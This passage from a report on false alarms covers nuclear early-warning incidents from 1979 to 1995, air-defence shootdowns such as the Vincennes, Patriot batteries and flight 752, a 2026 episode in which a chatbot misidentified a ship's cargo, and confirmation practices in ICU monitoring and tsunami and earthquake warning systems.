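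The simulated attack appeared on the live system for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The decisive evidence came from the sensors. After six minutes, the satellite data had still not confirmed any launches, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Officers established that the attack was not real before they looked for the harmless cause.

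By then, missile crews had gone on heightened alert, bomber crews had run to their planes, and at least ten fighters had taken off. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war had also taken off, without the president on board.

Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, described in his memoirs what Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, had told him about that night. Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, but he waited for confirmation before calling him. Odom called again and seemed to confirm the attack, now reporting 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

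Gates published this second-hand account 17 years after the event, so its details may be unreliable. If it is accurate, Brzezinski applied his own hold rule, and it nearly failed. He had asked for confirmation without specifying where it should come from, and in the second call he received more of the same false data.

Pentagon sources told reporters that the alarm had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read the press reports and wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Administration officials replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply was insulting. He also wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

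NORAD's main remedy was a $16 million test center in Colorado Springs with its own computers, physically and electrically separate from the warning system. Engineers could test software there without any connection to the live screens. This prevents one common-cause failure and does not depend on anyone's judgment during an alarm.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

The alarm of 3 June 1980 is the best documented of the five, because several officials wrote accounts of it. Podvig combined them into one timeline. The accounts differ on some times and on the order of events, so the times below are approximate.

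| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows two missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC's duty controller sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | Crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
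| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports no attack |
| 2:57 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC had a second, independent source from the start. Satellites and the coastal radars used to detect submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to its command post, where the displays showed no sign of an attack. The crews still started their engines, because the duty officer's instructions were to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. The second source did not affect that first step because the procedure did not require anyone to consult it.

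The staff quickly worked out that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts. Nobody yet knew about the chip. As in November, people rejected the alarm without a harmless explanation for it.

It is harder to understand why the incident then lasted half an hour. Hart and Goldwater accepted that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference only to reassure everyone. Podvig calls this explanation far too generous. NORAD had given its all-clear 21 minutes earlier, and the conference prompted an aircraft to take off. Podvig suspects that operators followed their checklists, which did not cover what to do when nobody trusted the display.

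The events of 6 June support him. NORAD had returned its computers to their 3 June configuration in the hope of reproducing the error, and the error recurred. SAC sounded its alarm and sent the crews out again, although everyone knew that the system was producing false messages. The Pentagon's conference ended after two minutes, but SAC kept its alert going for 13 minutes more.

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip replaced some zeros with twos. Podvig notes that this doesn't explain every false reading. One command post briefly showed 9,000 missiles on 28 May, and another showed six on 6 June. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests.

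NORAD stopped sending test messages that looked like attack warnings and installed a display of what it was transmitting to the other posts. SAC also changed its instructions so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. SAC adopted this confirmation rule for one of the earliest steps in the response only after two false alarms in four days.

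Podvig wrote his reconstruction with AI in mind. Operators in 1980 took a screen of random numbers seriously even though the sensors contradicted it. He asks readers to imagine that the screen had instead shown a sophisticated algorithm's assessment. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the algorithm had reached its result. The 1980 numbers were also visibly absurd, and at one point the display showed 220 missiles that had already landed. A system that produced a coherent picture of an attack from bad data would have removed every reason for doubt but one of the three, which was that the sensors had detected no attack.

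### The Soviet satellite alarm, September 1983

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives a less dramatic account than the popular version of this story, in which Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war by refusing to report an attack.

On the night of 26 September, a computer at the command center for Soviet warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more a few minutes later. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. They also looked at the picture from the satellite's sensor, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov then reported the alarm as false. By his own account, he doubted that a real attack would be so small, did not trust such a new system, and thought a surprise attack unlikely. The Soviet military had accepted the satellite system for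 service only nine months before.

His second source was far from independent, because the picture came from the same satellites as the alarm. Looking at it could check the software but not the sensor. That was enough in this case, as an official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The crew's software check had missed the fault, which shows why a clean self-test shouldn't be treated as evidence that an alarm is real.

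The alarm apparently went automatically up the whole chain to the central command post of the General Staff, so Petrov could not have kept it from his superiors. His assessment followed it. Alarms reached that post fairly regularly. Podvig found no evidence that the officers there were preparing to treat this one as an attack, and he thinks they would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov, although his report helped.

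Soviet procedure also made it harder to launch on a false alarm. In peacetime the forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the General Staff judged an alarm valid, its duty officer would set up a call with the political and military leaders, who could issue a "preliminary command" that opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, which it expected to come from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then the leaders could choose not to respond.

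The Soviet Union therefore waited for an explosion as its second source of evidence, since sunlight cannot be mistaken for one. It could wait because its planners expected enough weapons to survive. According to one Soviet document, the military assumed that only about 15 percent of its mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Barrett and colleagues assumed that, in an attack by land-based missiles, Soviet or Russian leaders would have between nine and 23 minutes to act on a warning from a single kind of sensor. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders in 1983 did not need to act within that time.

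People were slow to trust the system in other Soviet cases as well. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East, without telling his superiors, ran a training program to impress a visiting party official. The computer reported an attack from China to every higher command center, and the warning army's command post cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 missile command centers an order to go on combat alert, but only one obeyed.

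Podvig lists this distrust among the factors that reduced the danger, along with the policy of retaliating late and the expectation that a nuclear war would follow a long crisis. A more accurate warning system could weaken the distrust, because officers who have never seen a false alarm may not learn to doubt the screen the way officers who see one every month do.

The policy of retaliating late may have changed as well. Russia's published doctrine of 2020 allows nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the basic procedures may be the same, since the reasons for them have not changed. But he expects false alarms to become more dangerous if Russia does move to launch on warning.

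### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

Scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway on 25 January 1995 to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and rose to about 1,500 kilometres, in view of a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula. By all indications, the warning system raised an alarm. Barrett and colleagues describe the suspected threat as a Trident missile from a submarine. In their model, Russian leaders have between zero and one minute to decide during such an attack.

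Norway had given notice of the launch beforehand, so a harmless explanation was available, but the notice most likely never reached the radar operators. The rocket was also much larger than any launched from the site before. A second kind of sensor would not necessarily have helped, since it too would have detected a real rocket. The useful evidence was Norway's notice, which was in another office. Afterwards Norway changed the way it gives notice.

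The most famous part of the story, that President Boris Yeltsin used his "nuclear suitcase", is probably untrue. The suitcase is a terminal for talking to commanders and authorising a launch. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used it, but Podvig reports that no disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed this, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to him the day after the rocket launch. A Russian news agency had also reported that missile defences had shot the rocket down, although Russia had none in the region. It withdrew the story within about an hour.

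If Yeltsin did use the terminal, he and his commanders could at most have issued the preliminary command at that stage. No account suggests that they issued it.

This correction affects the 2013 fault-tree study, which used this single case to estimate a one-third chance that a serious false alarm in calm times would lead to a launch. Without the case, the same formula gives one-half. The higher figure is not evidence that leaders are more likely to launch, because the estimate depended almost entirely on the formula and very little on history.

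### When one sensor is enough

None of these alarms came during a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, and the rules might be looser in such a crisis. In calm times, according to the supplement by Barrett and colleagues, a high-confidence warning normally needed a satellite report and confirmation from more than one separate ground radar system, and only a high-confidence warning would bring in the president. By Bruce Blair's account of American practice, a single sensor could justify a high-confidence warning in a crisis, and a sensor lost to presumed hostile action counted as a sign of attack. According to the supplement, this was because sabotage or jamming might have caused an unexplained failure.

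A crisis could therefore reduce the requirement from three sensor systems to one. The alarms of 1960, 1983 and 1995 each came from a single kind of sensor, so each could have met the lower standard. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 came from computers without any sensor report, so they would not have met that standard as long as somebody checked the sensors.

An attack is more likely in a crisis, but false alarms may also become more frequent. Hart and Goldwater noted that moving or reconfiguring sensors can produce unusual data, and commanders who feared an attack would have reason to do both. The National Security Archive also mentions false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis that stayed almost unknown for many years. The rule therefore removes the second source when false alarms may be more common and leaders are readier to believe them.

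Russian doctrine may go further. The supplement cites an account in which an attack on key parts of the warning or command system during a crisis could lead Russia to consider striking first. If that account is right, an unexplained radar failure would be dangerous even if no sensor had reported a missile.

Blair was writing about the Cold War, and outsiders do not know whether either country still works this way. Designers of warning software should find out before they copy existing procedures, because a decision-support system that followed the American rule would automatically lower its standard of evidence whenever commanders raised the alert level.

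### The alarms nobody can study

Every known false alarm ended without a launch, but one that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to record it. There are therefore no failures to compare with the successes. In each of the better-documented cases, somebody doubted the warning or checked another source, but this does not establish that doing so prevented a launch. People may do the same just as often in alarms that would have ended safely anyway.

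Secrecy hides other cases. Podvig says documents on Soviet accidents are virtually nonexistent, and most of what he knows comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. The American record is better, but the alarm of 28 May 1980 became public only in 2012. GAO reported that false events continued after the repairs of 1980. In 1985 its auditors also found no sign that Congress was receiving the quarterly progress reports on modernisation that GAO had recommended.

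People who agree on the facts of a case can still disagree about how dangerous it was, because each judgment depends on a guess about events that did not happen. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked in June 1980, because people caught the machine's mistake. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan thought the outcome might have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been more tense.

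The alarms cannot be rerun without the second source to see what difference it made. In November 1979 the alarm ended because satellites had detected no launches, but without that evidence officers might have noticed something else or waited for the radars. In 1983 the Soviet practice of waiting for explosions would have remained a safeguard whatever Petrov reported. The American cases are better evidence for independent confirmation than the Soviet and Russian ones because in them the sensor data visibly changed what people believed. The evidence for prepared benign explanations is thinner. The 1983 alarm is the only one in which the officer on duty demonstrably reasoned about whether an attack made sense, and even he did not identify the actual cause.

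## Air-defence and intelligence cases where confirmation failed

None of the known nuclear false alarms led to a launch, but air-defence crews have fired several times after misidentifying a target. Investigators had recordings and witnesses, so these cases are good evidence about how crews check identifications under pressure. They are weak evidence about what a president would do, because the crews faced aircraft and conventional missiles, often during fighting, and a captain or even a single operator could fire.

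### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

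The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after his radar first detected the plane. He had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and most of his attention was on the gunboats. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision.

The ship's Aegis combat system had the right data throughout. Its tapes show a plane climbing steadily inside its air corridor and broadcasting a civilian transponder code. The mistake began with a separate transponder reader. An operator had set it to the area around the airport, and it stayed on that area as the plane flew away. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, broadcasting a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague attached that label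 to the plane on the large shared screen.

The plane kept its label even though the military code never came back. In the last half minute before the order to fire, the officer who kept the air picture reported that the plane was descending, as an attacker might. His own console showed it climbing through about 12,000 feet, but the shared screen could not display altitude. Rogers's air-warfare adviser could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he trusted the men who had made the report and passed it on.

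Three other crew members also believed that the plane was descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that they may not have reached this view independently. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of a threat misperceive data that contradict it. A mix-up between tracks may also have contributed. The airliner's first track number was reassigned to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, and a crew member briefly called up that number. Some of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at about 445 knots, when its real speed was about 380. The similarity between the remembered speed and the other aircraft's speed could be a coincidence, and it does not explain the crew's mistake about altitude.

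Rogers had several ways to check the identification:

| Check | What it could have shown | Why it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude on the consoles | A steady climb | The adviser relied on spoken reports |
| USS Sides, 18 miles away | A regular airline flight, which two of its crew recognised | Their own duty officer did not recall hearing them |
| The airline timetable | A flight to Dubai that morning | The plane left 27 minutes late |
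| Radio warnings | A reply from the pilots | The wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant |
| Aiming a fire-control radar at the plane | A military pilot might turn away | Airliners cannot normally detect such a radar |

The captain of the Sides also judged the plane harmless, partly because an F-14 had little ability to attack ships. Rogers believed F-14s could carry anti-ship missiles and counted this as a reason to fire. Fogarty's timeline includes no message in which the two captains compared their views.

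The crew of the Vincennes also had a harmless explanation available. About three minutes before the ship fired its missiles, an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Nobody was assigned to test the idea, so it had no further effect.

Rogers had planned to fire when the plane was 20 miles away but waited because his crew had detected no military radar signals from it. This gained about a minute and a half. The main new information in that time was the false report that the plane was descending, so waiting made the case for firing look stronger.

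The reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the combat system. Crist wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted this in his endorsement of Fogarty's report. He argued that without the F-14 label, the plane would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, better data would not have been enough, because the procedure treated an unknown aircraft as an enemy until proven otherwise.

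Crowe at first repeated the crew's version in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he said the plane was diving outside its air corridor, whereas Fogarty found that it was climbing inside it. The tapes revealed the mistake only after the shooting.

Crowe recommended that the shared screen show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that a senior officer confirm any report that changed the tactical picture just before firing. The Navy also paid for research on better displays. Crist had censured the air-warfare adviser for failing to check his information, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure on Crowe's advice. Crowe was right that it is impossible to double-check every report in battle, but looking at one altitude reading would have taken a second or two.

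### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The crew of the Vincennes believed one another over correct data from a machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crews of Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and other missiles, made the opposite mistake by trusting incorrect data from a machine.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado bomber returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because of its speed and angle of descent. The classification criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were too broad for Iraq. The Patriot crew believed the missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

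The battery did check by sending an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but it got no reply. The board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably failed without its crew noticing. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler kind of query. Other units could have supplied a wider picture of the air traffic, but the battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

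The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed and the software would have reclassified it. Of all these cases, this finding gives the most direct support for holding fire while the data are ambiguous. But the crew had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice in recognising false alarms.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. During those ten days, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments indicated that a hostile radar was tracking him fired at a Patriot battery and damaged its radar.

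In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It compared nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Roughly 60 batteries were watching those flights, so even a tiny error rate per observation would lead to some shots at friendly aircraft. The panel recommended giving operators more control over the system's main actions, with new software, displays and training. The British inquiry also called for changes to the classification criteria, the rules for firing and the checks on transponders.

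### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected a counterattack.

Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau traced the mistake to a mobile missile launcher. The crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it with north, so every direction on its display was wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport looked like an object approaching Tehran from the south-west. The radar had detected a real aircraft but the display showed the wrong direction, so checking the same display again could not have revealed the error.

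The operator fired about 45 seconds after detecting the plane. He had tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. According to the bureau, he was not allowed to fire without approval, but he fired after receiving no response. Civilian controllers had the information he needed, since they were following the flight and had obtained clearance from the military before it left. If scheduled departures had been plotted beside his radar picture, he would have seen an airliner leaving at that minute but none where his display put the target. This mismatch might have led him to suspect that the radar was misaligned.

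Iran blamed the launcher's crew, and an Iranian military court convicted ten people in 2023. A Canadian government team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, but objected that blaming the crew left out the senior officials who had kept the airspace open while expecting an attack. Many of the later reforms aimed to keep airliners away from danger. Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, started an international campaign to get states to close their airspace faster in a conflict. Closures would keep out airliners, the most likely harmless explanation for an unidentified target, but would not help an operator recognise one.

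### A Chinese ship and a chatbot, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 18 September 2026).

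No official inquiry has reported on the episode, so the evidence is much weaker than for the shootings. The article, which nuclear-news (2026) reposted, relies on unnamed sources, and their number varies with the detail:

| Detail | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| US forces planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
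| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
| A chatbot misidentified the cargo | Number not given |
| Similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in US intelligence | One |

The Pentagon and the command where the reporting originated did not respond to CNN, which could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* and Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) soon repeated the story, but both attribute it to CNN, so neither independently confirms it.

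The chatbot had combined public information with secret intercepts. The analyst then used AI again to turn its answer into a standard intelligence report, a format that officers trust. That step could easily have removed any sign of uncertainty in the original exchange. A reader of the report could also have mistaken the combined information for agreement between two sources, although one program had interpreted both.

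Officials found the error just before the operation was due to begin, by tracing the report's claim back to its origin, much as officers in 1979 looked at raw satellite data. This took no new sensor or second agency. CNN does not explain what prompted the check, so it is unclear whether a procedure required it or somebody happened to have doubts. Its sources described no single government-wide standard for verifying such tools' output, and the article mentions no change made as a result.

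### Time, explanations and second sources compared

| Case | Time available | Harmless explanation in view | Second source consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Seven minutes, with under one for the final decision | Yes, but nobody tested it | Radio warnings brought no reply; nobody asked the Sides |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About one minute | None on record | The electronic query brought no reply |
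| Flight 752 | About 45 seconds | None on record | The coordination centre did not reply |
| Chinese ship | Probably hours or days | None reported | Officials checked how the report was made |

The crews in all three shootings tried to consult something beyond their own display, got no answer and fired anyway. Silence was poor evidence each time, because a badly addressed warning, a dead transponder or a broken link would also produce it. An attacker would probably have stayed silent too, so the crews were right not to be reassured, but the silence should have changed their estimate of the threat very little. A rule that only required them to consult a second source would not have saved any of these aircraft. The rule also had to specify what to do when no answer came.

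The clearest difference between the ship case and the shootings is the time available. A ship moves slowly, so waiting another day to board it would have done little harm. Officials had that time from the start but used it for checking only at the end. The Vincennes crew also had enough time to read an altitude. More time would probably have helped the Tornado, because its changing path would have corrected the software without human action. It would have helped flight 752 less, unless the operator had used it to restore contact with the centre.

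### The alarms that no inquiry examined

Boards of inquiry investigate disasters but not alarms that crews correctly dismiss, so the cases above cannot show how often unanswered checks or ignored benign explanations lead to a shooting.

Fogarty's report gives some rare data on the missing cases. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. Iran's last confirmed air attack on shipping had come in February, so apparently none of the 150 challenges involved a real attack. Even so, the true rate could have been as high as about one attack in 50 challenges, at 95 percent confidence. The chance of an attack was probably higher on 3 July, with a gun battle under way, but an unanswered challenge was still a weak sign of one.

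Challenging aircraft could also endanger them. On 8 June the USS Halyburton ordered a British Airways flight to turn, and the plane nearly collided with another airliner. Neither the crew's mistake nor the false alarm behind it led to a shooting, and the case is on record mainly because Dubai's air traffic controllers protested.

Missed attacks also lead to inquiries, which push the rules in the opposite direction. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors, after the crew failed to defend the ship. The Navy then told its captains more explicitly that they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. Rogers operated under those rules in the Gulf, and Fogarty listed the memory of the Stark among the pressures on him. Rules that follow the latest disaster can therefore swing between too much caution and too little. To set them well, a navy would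 need records of the alarms that ended without incident, including how long each took to resolve and which check resolved it.

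## Civil alarm systems where delay and corroboration have been measured

Hospitals have the kind of alarm records that navies lack, because monitors in an intensive care unit sound several times an hour and a researcher at the bedside can time each alarm and note whether anyone acted on it. Tsunami and earthquake warnings are rarer, but the agencies that issue them publish accounts of their mistakes. These systems all deal with civil hazards, so they provide evidence about alarms and sensors, not about nuclear decisions.

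### A few seconds' delay in intensive care

Most bedside monitors sound an alarm as soon as a reading crosses a set limit. With a delay, the monitor sounds only if the reading stays past the limit for a set time. *Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care* (Görges, 2011) reprints a study of such delays that Görges and two colleagues published in 2009. An observer spent 200 hours in the rooms of 22 patients on breathing machines and recorded 1,214 alarms.

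Staff acted on 23 percent of the alarms within five minutes. They ignored or silenced 41 percent, and no qualified person responded to the other 36 percent. Half of all alarms lasted 17 seconds or less. Görges and his colleagues used the recorded durations to calculate how many of the 934 ignored or unanswered alarms a delay would have prevented.

| Change | Ignored or unanswered alarms left |
|---|---|
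| None | 934 |
| 14-second delay | About 455 (51% fewer) |
| 19-second delay | About 307 (67% fewer) |
| 19-second delay, plus software that recognises routine care such as washing | 274 (71% fewer) |

These results are calculated, because the 19-second delay was never switched on. An ignored alarm can also be real, since a nurse may already be treating its cause. The delay would have silenced useful alarms shorter than 19 seconds and made longer ones 19 seconds late. Pierson (2009), in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, thought the delay might be safe if alarms for a stopped heart or stopped breathing still sounded immediately.

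The benefit of a longer delay also varies with the type of alarm. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that ten more seconds of delay might prevent 42 percent of low-oxygen alarms and 55 percent of slow-heartbeat alarms, but only 11 percent of low-blood-pressure alarms. It describes these figures as hypothetical maximums because the records could not show which patients would have got worse.

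A short delay works in hospitals because many unhelpful alarms clear by themselves within seconds. A 19-second delay would not have stopped the nuclear false alarms of November 1979, when a simulated attack stayed on the live system for three minutes, or June 1980, when false numbers were still appearing 12 minutes after the first ones. In missile warning, waiting is useful mainly because another sensor may report in the meantime.

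### A second signal from the same heart

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, researchers checked 12,671 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms and found that 89 percent were false. Among the alarms for a stopped heart, 67 percent were false.

Electrodes on the skin detect the heart's electrical activity, while a pressure line in an artery or a light sensor on a finger detects the pulse of blood. A loose electrode can make it look as if the heart has stopped, but a steady pulse indicates that it is still beating. Comparing the two signals is similar to dual phenomenology in missile warning. The two heart signals are not fully independent either, because a patient's movement can disturb both.

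*Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes a public competition to build software that identifies false alarms. The organisers collected 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening heart rhythms from four hospitals in the United States and Europe, and experts labelled each alarm true or false. Teams built their software using 750 of the recordings, and the organisers scored it on the other 500, which they kept secret. In one event the software could use only the data up to the alarm, while in the other it could also use the next 30 seconds. The scoring formula penalised suppressing a true alarm five times as heavily as letting a false one sound.

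According to *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, the winning software in the first event suppressed 88 percent of the false alarms but also 8 percent of the true ones. In the second event, which allowed 30 more seconds, the winning software suppressed 80 percent of the false alarms and 1 percent of the true ones. Different teams won the two events, so the extra time may not explain the whole difference.

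Suppose both programs ran in a unit where, as in the larger study, 89 percent of alarms were false. Out of 1,000 alarms, the results would be roughly:

| | No filter | Filter at once | Filter after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms that sound | 888 | 107 | 178 |
| True alarms lost | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Waiting would save about eight true alarms and let through 71 more false ones. That is worthwhile if losing a true alarm is more than nine times as bad as hearing a false one, which seems right for a stopped heart. If it is only five times as bad, the weight used in the competition, the immediate filter would do better in this unit. Somebody therefore has to decide how much worse one error is than the other before using the data to choose how long to wait.

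The second signal also checks some rhythms better than others. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* describes an earlier method, by Aboukhalil and colleagues, that compared heart alarms with arterial blood pressure. It suppressed 60 percent of false alarms and no true ones, except for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, where it suppressed 9 percent of true alarms. The heart can still pump blood during this rhythm, so a pulse does not prove that the alarm is false. Similarly, if a radar lacks a clear view of a missile's path, its failure to detect the missile does not prove that a warning is false.

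Clifford and colleagues built a similar caution into the sample program they gave the teams. The program cancelled an alarm for a stopped heart only if the pulse signal was high quality. A weak or missing pulse signal left the alarm on, because either a stopped heart or a disconnected sensor can cause it.

### Pressure sensors on the ocean floor

A large undersea earthquake does not always cause a dangerous tsunami. American warning centers used to judge the danger by the earthquake and by readings from coastal tide gauges, which depend heavily on the shape of the local seabed. *Evolution of tsunami warning systems and products* (Bernard and Titov, 2015) puts that system's false-alarm rate at 75 percent, counting as false any evacuation for a tsunami that did not flood the land. A false alarm in 1986 prompted an evacuation of Waikiki that left cars gridlocked inside the evacuation zone and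 cost Hawaii about $41 million by the state's estimate.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the American warning centers, then developed a sensor that measures the tsunami itself. A recorder on the deep seabed detects the change in water pressure as the wave passes overhead. Ordinary wind waves barely affect the reading at that depth. The recorder sends the reading by sound to a buoy, which relays it by satellite.

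The sensors first proved useful on 17 November 2003, after a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in the Aleutian Islands off Alaska. Scientists put data from two of the buoys into a computer model, which forecast a tsunami of only 0.3 metres in Hawaii, and officials ordered no evacuation. The waves arrived about five hours after the earthquake. At Hilo the water rose about 21 centimetres, two centimetres more than the forecast for that harbour, according to Science News' *Killer Waves*. The National Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami of 17 November 2003* lists 44 centimetres at Hilo, but that is the height from trough to peak, so the two figures agree.

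NOAA estimated that avoiding an evacuation saved Hawaii $68 million. The figure seems to be the cost of the 1986 evacuation adjusted for inflation, not a new measurement.

One success does not establish a new false-alarm rate, and Bernard and Titov give no later figure to compare with the 75 percent. Needless evacuations continued. In October 2012, four years after the network had grown from six stations to 39, an earthquake struck off British Columbia. Civil Beat (2012) reported that the warning center first announced that there was no threat to Hawaii, then reversed itself about two hours later. Hawaii evacuated its coasts, but the tsunami was barely noticeable.

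The sensors can confirm a tsunami only once it reaches them. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Tsunami surge is less than 1 foot tall* (2007) reports that their data let officials call off a tsunami watch in January 2007, but that the wave had taken several hours to reach the buoys. The sensors also break down. Slides on OceanExpert, an online directory of marine scientists, report that a check on 17 March 2024 found 21 of the world's 74 stations silent or malfunctioning. A rule that treated a silent station as evidence of calm water would have been wrong about more than a quarter of the network.

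The same sensors have helped confirm a real danger. In March 2011, a forecast based on data from four buoys near Japan predicted flooding in Hawaii six hours before the tsunami arrived. Officials ordered an evacuation, and the tsunami flooded parts of every island but killed no one, according to *Introduction and Overview (1965–Present)*, a history of NOAA's tsunami research.

People on a coast near the earthquake may have only minutes to leave, so Japan has relied on a faster method there. By 1999 its weather agency could issue a warning within three minutes, using earthquake data alone. In 2011 the agency's quick first estimate of the earthquake was too low, and many people never received the corrected warnings. Missile warnings also vary in how much time they leave for confirmation, with less for a missile from a nearby submarine than for one from Russian territory. A single confirmation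 rule would therefore not suit both near and distant tsunamis, or both kinds of missile launch.

If a warning system checks its second source only after the first has raised an alarm, it can miss events that the first source cannot detect. When a volcano near Tonga erupted in 2022, warning centers that relied on earthquake data struggled to judge the tsunami, while an experimental forecast based on seabed sensors gave usable estimates. In missile warning, a radar detection should therefore be enough to open a conference of duty officers, even if no satellite has reported a launch.

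### Five seismometers and one bad connection

The US Geological Survey runs ShakeAlert, which is meant to warn people on the American west coast a few seconds before strong shaking reaches them. Traffic or building work can shake one seismometer, so the system checks for motion at several stations. Waiting for more stations delays the warning. The fastest earthquake waves travel at roughly six kilometres a second, so a station 20 kilometres further away reports about three seconds later.

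On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. People hundreds of miles away received phone alerts telling them to drop and hold on to something sturdy, according to Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*. ShakeAlert's operations leader, Robert de Groot, told the California broadcaster KQED that this was the system's first wholly false alert. Officials said at the time that at least four stations had detected ground motion.

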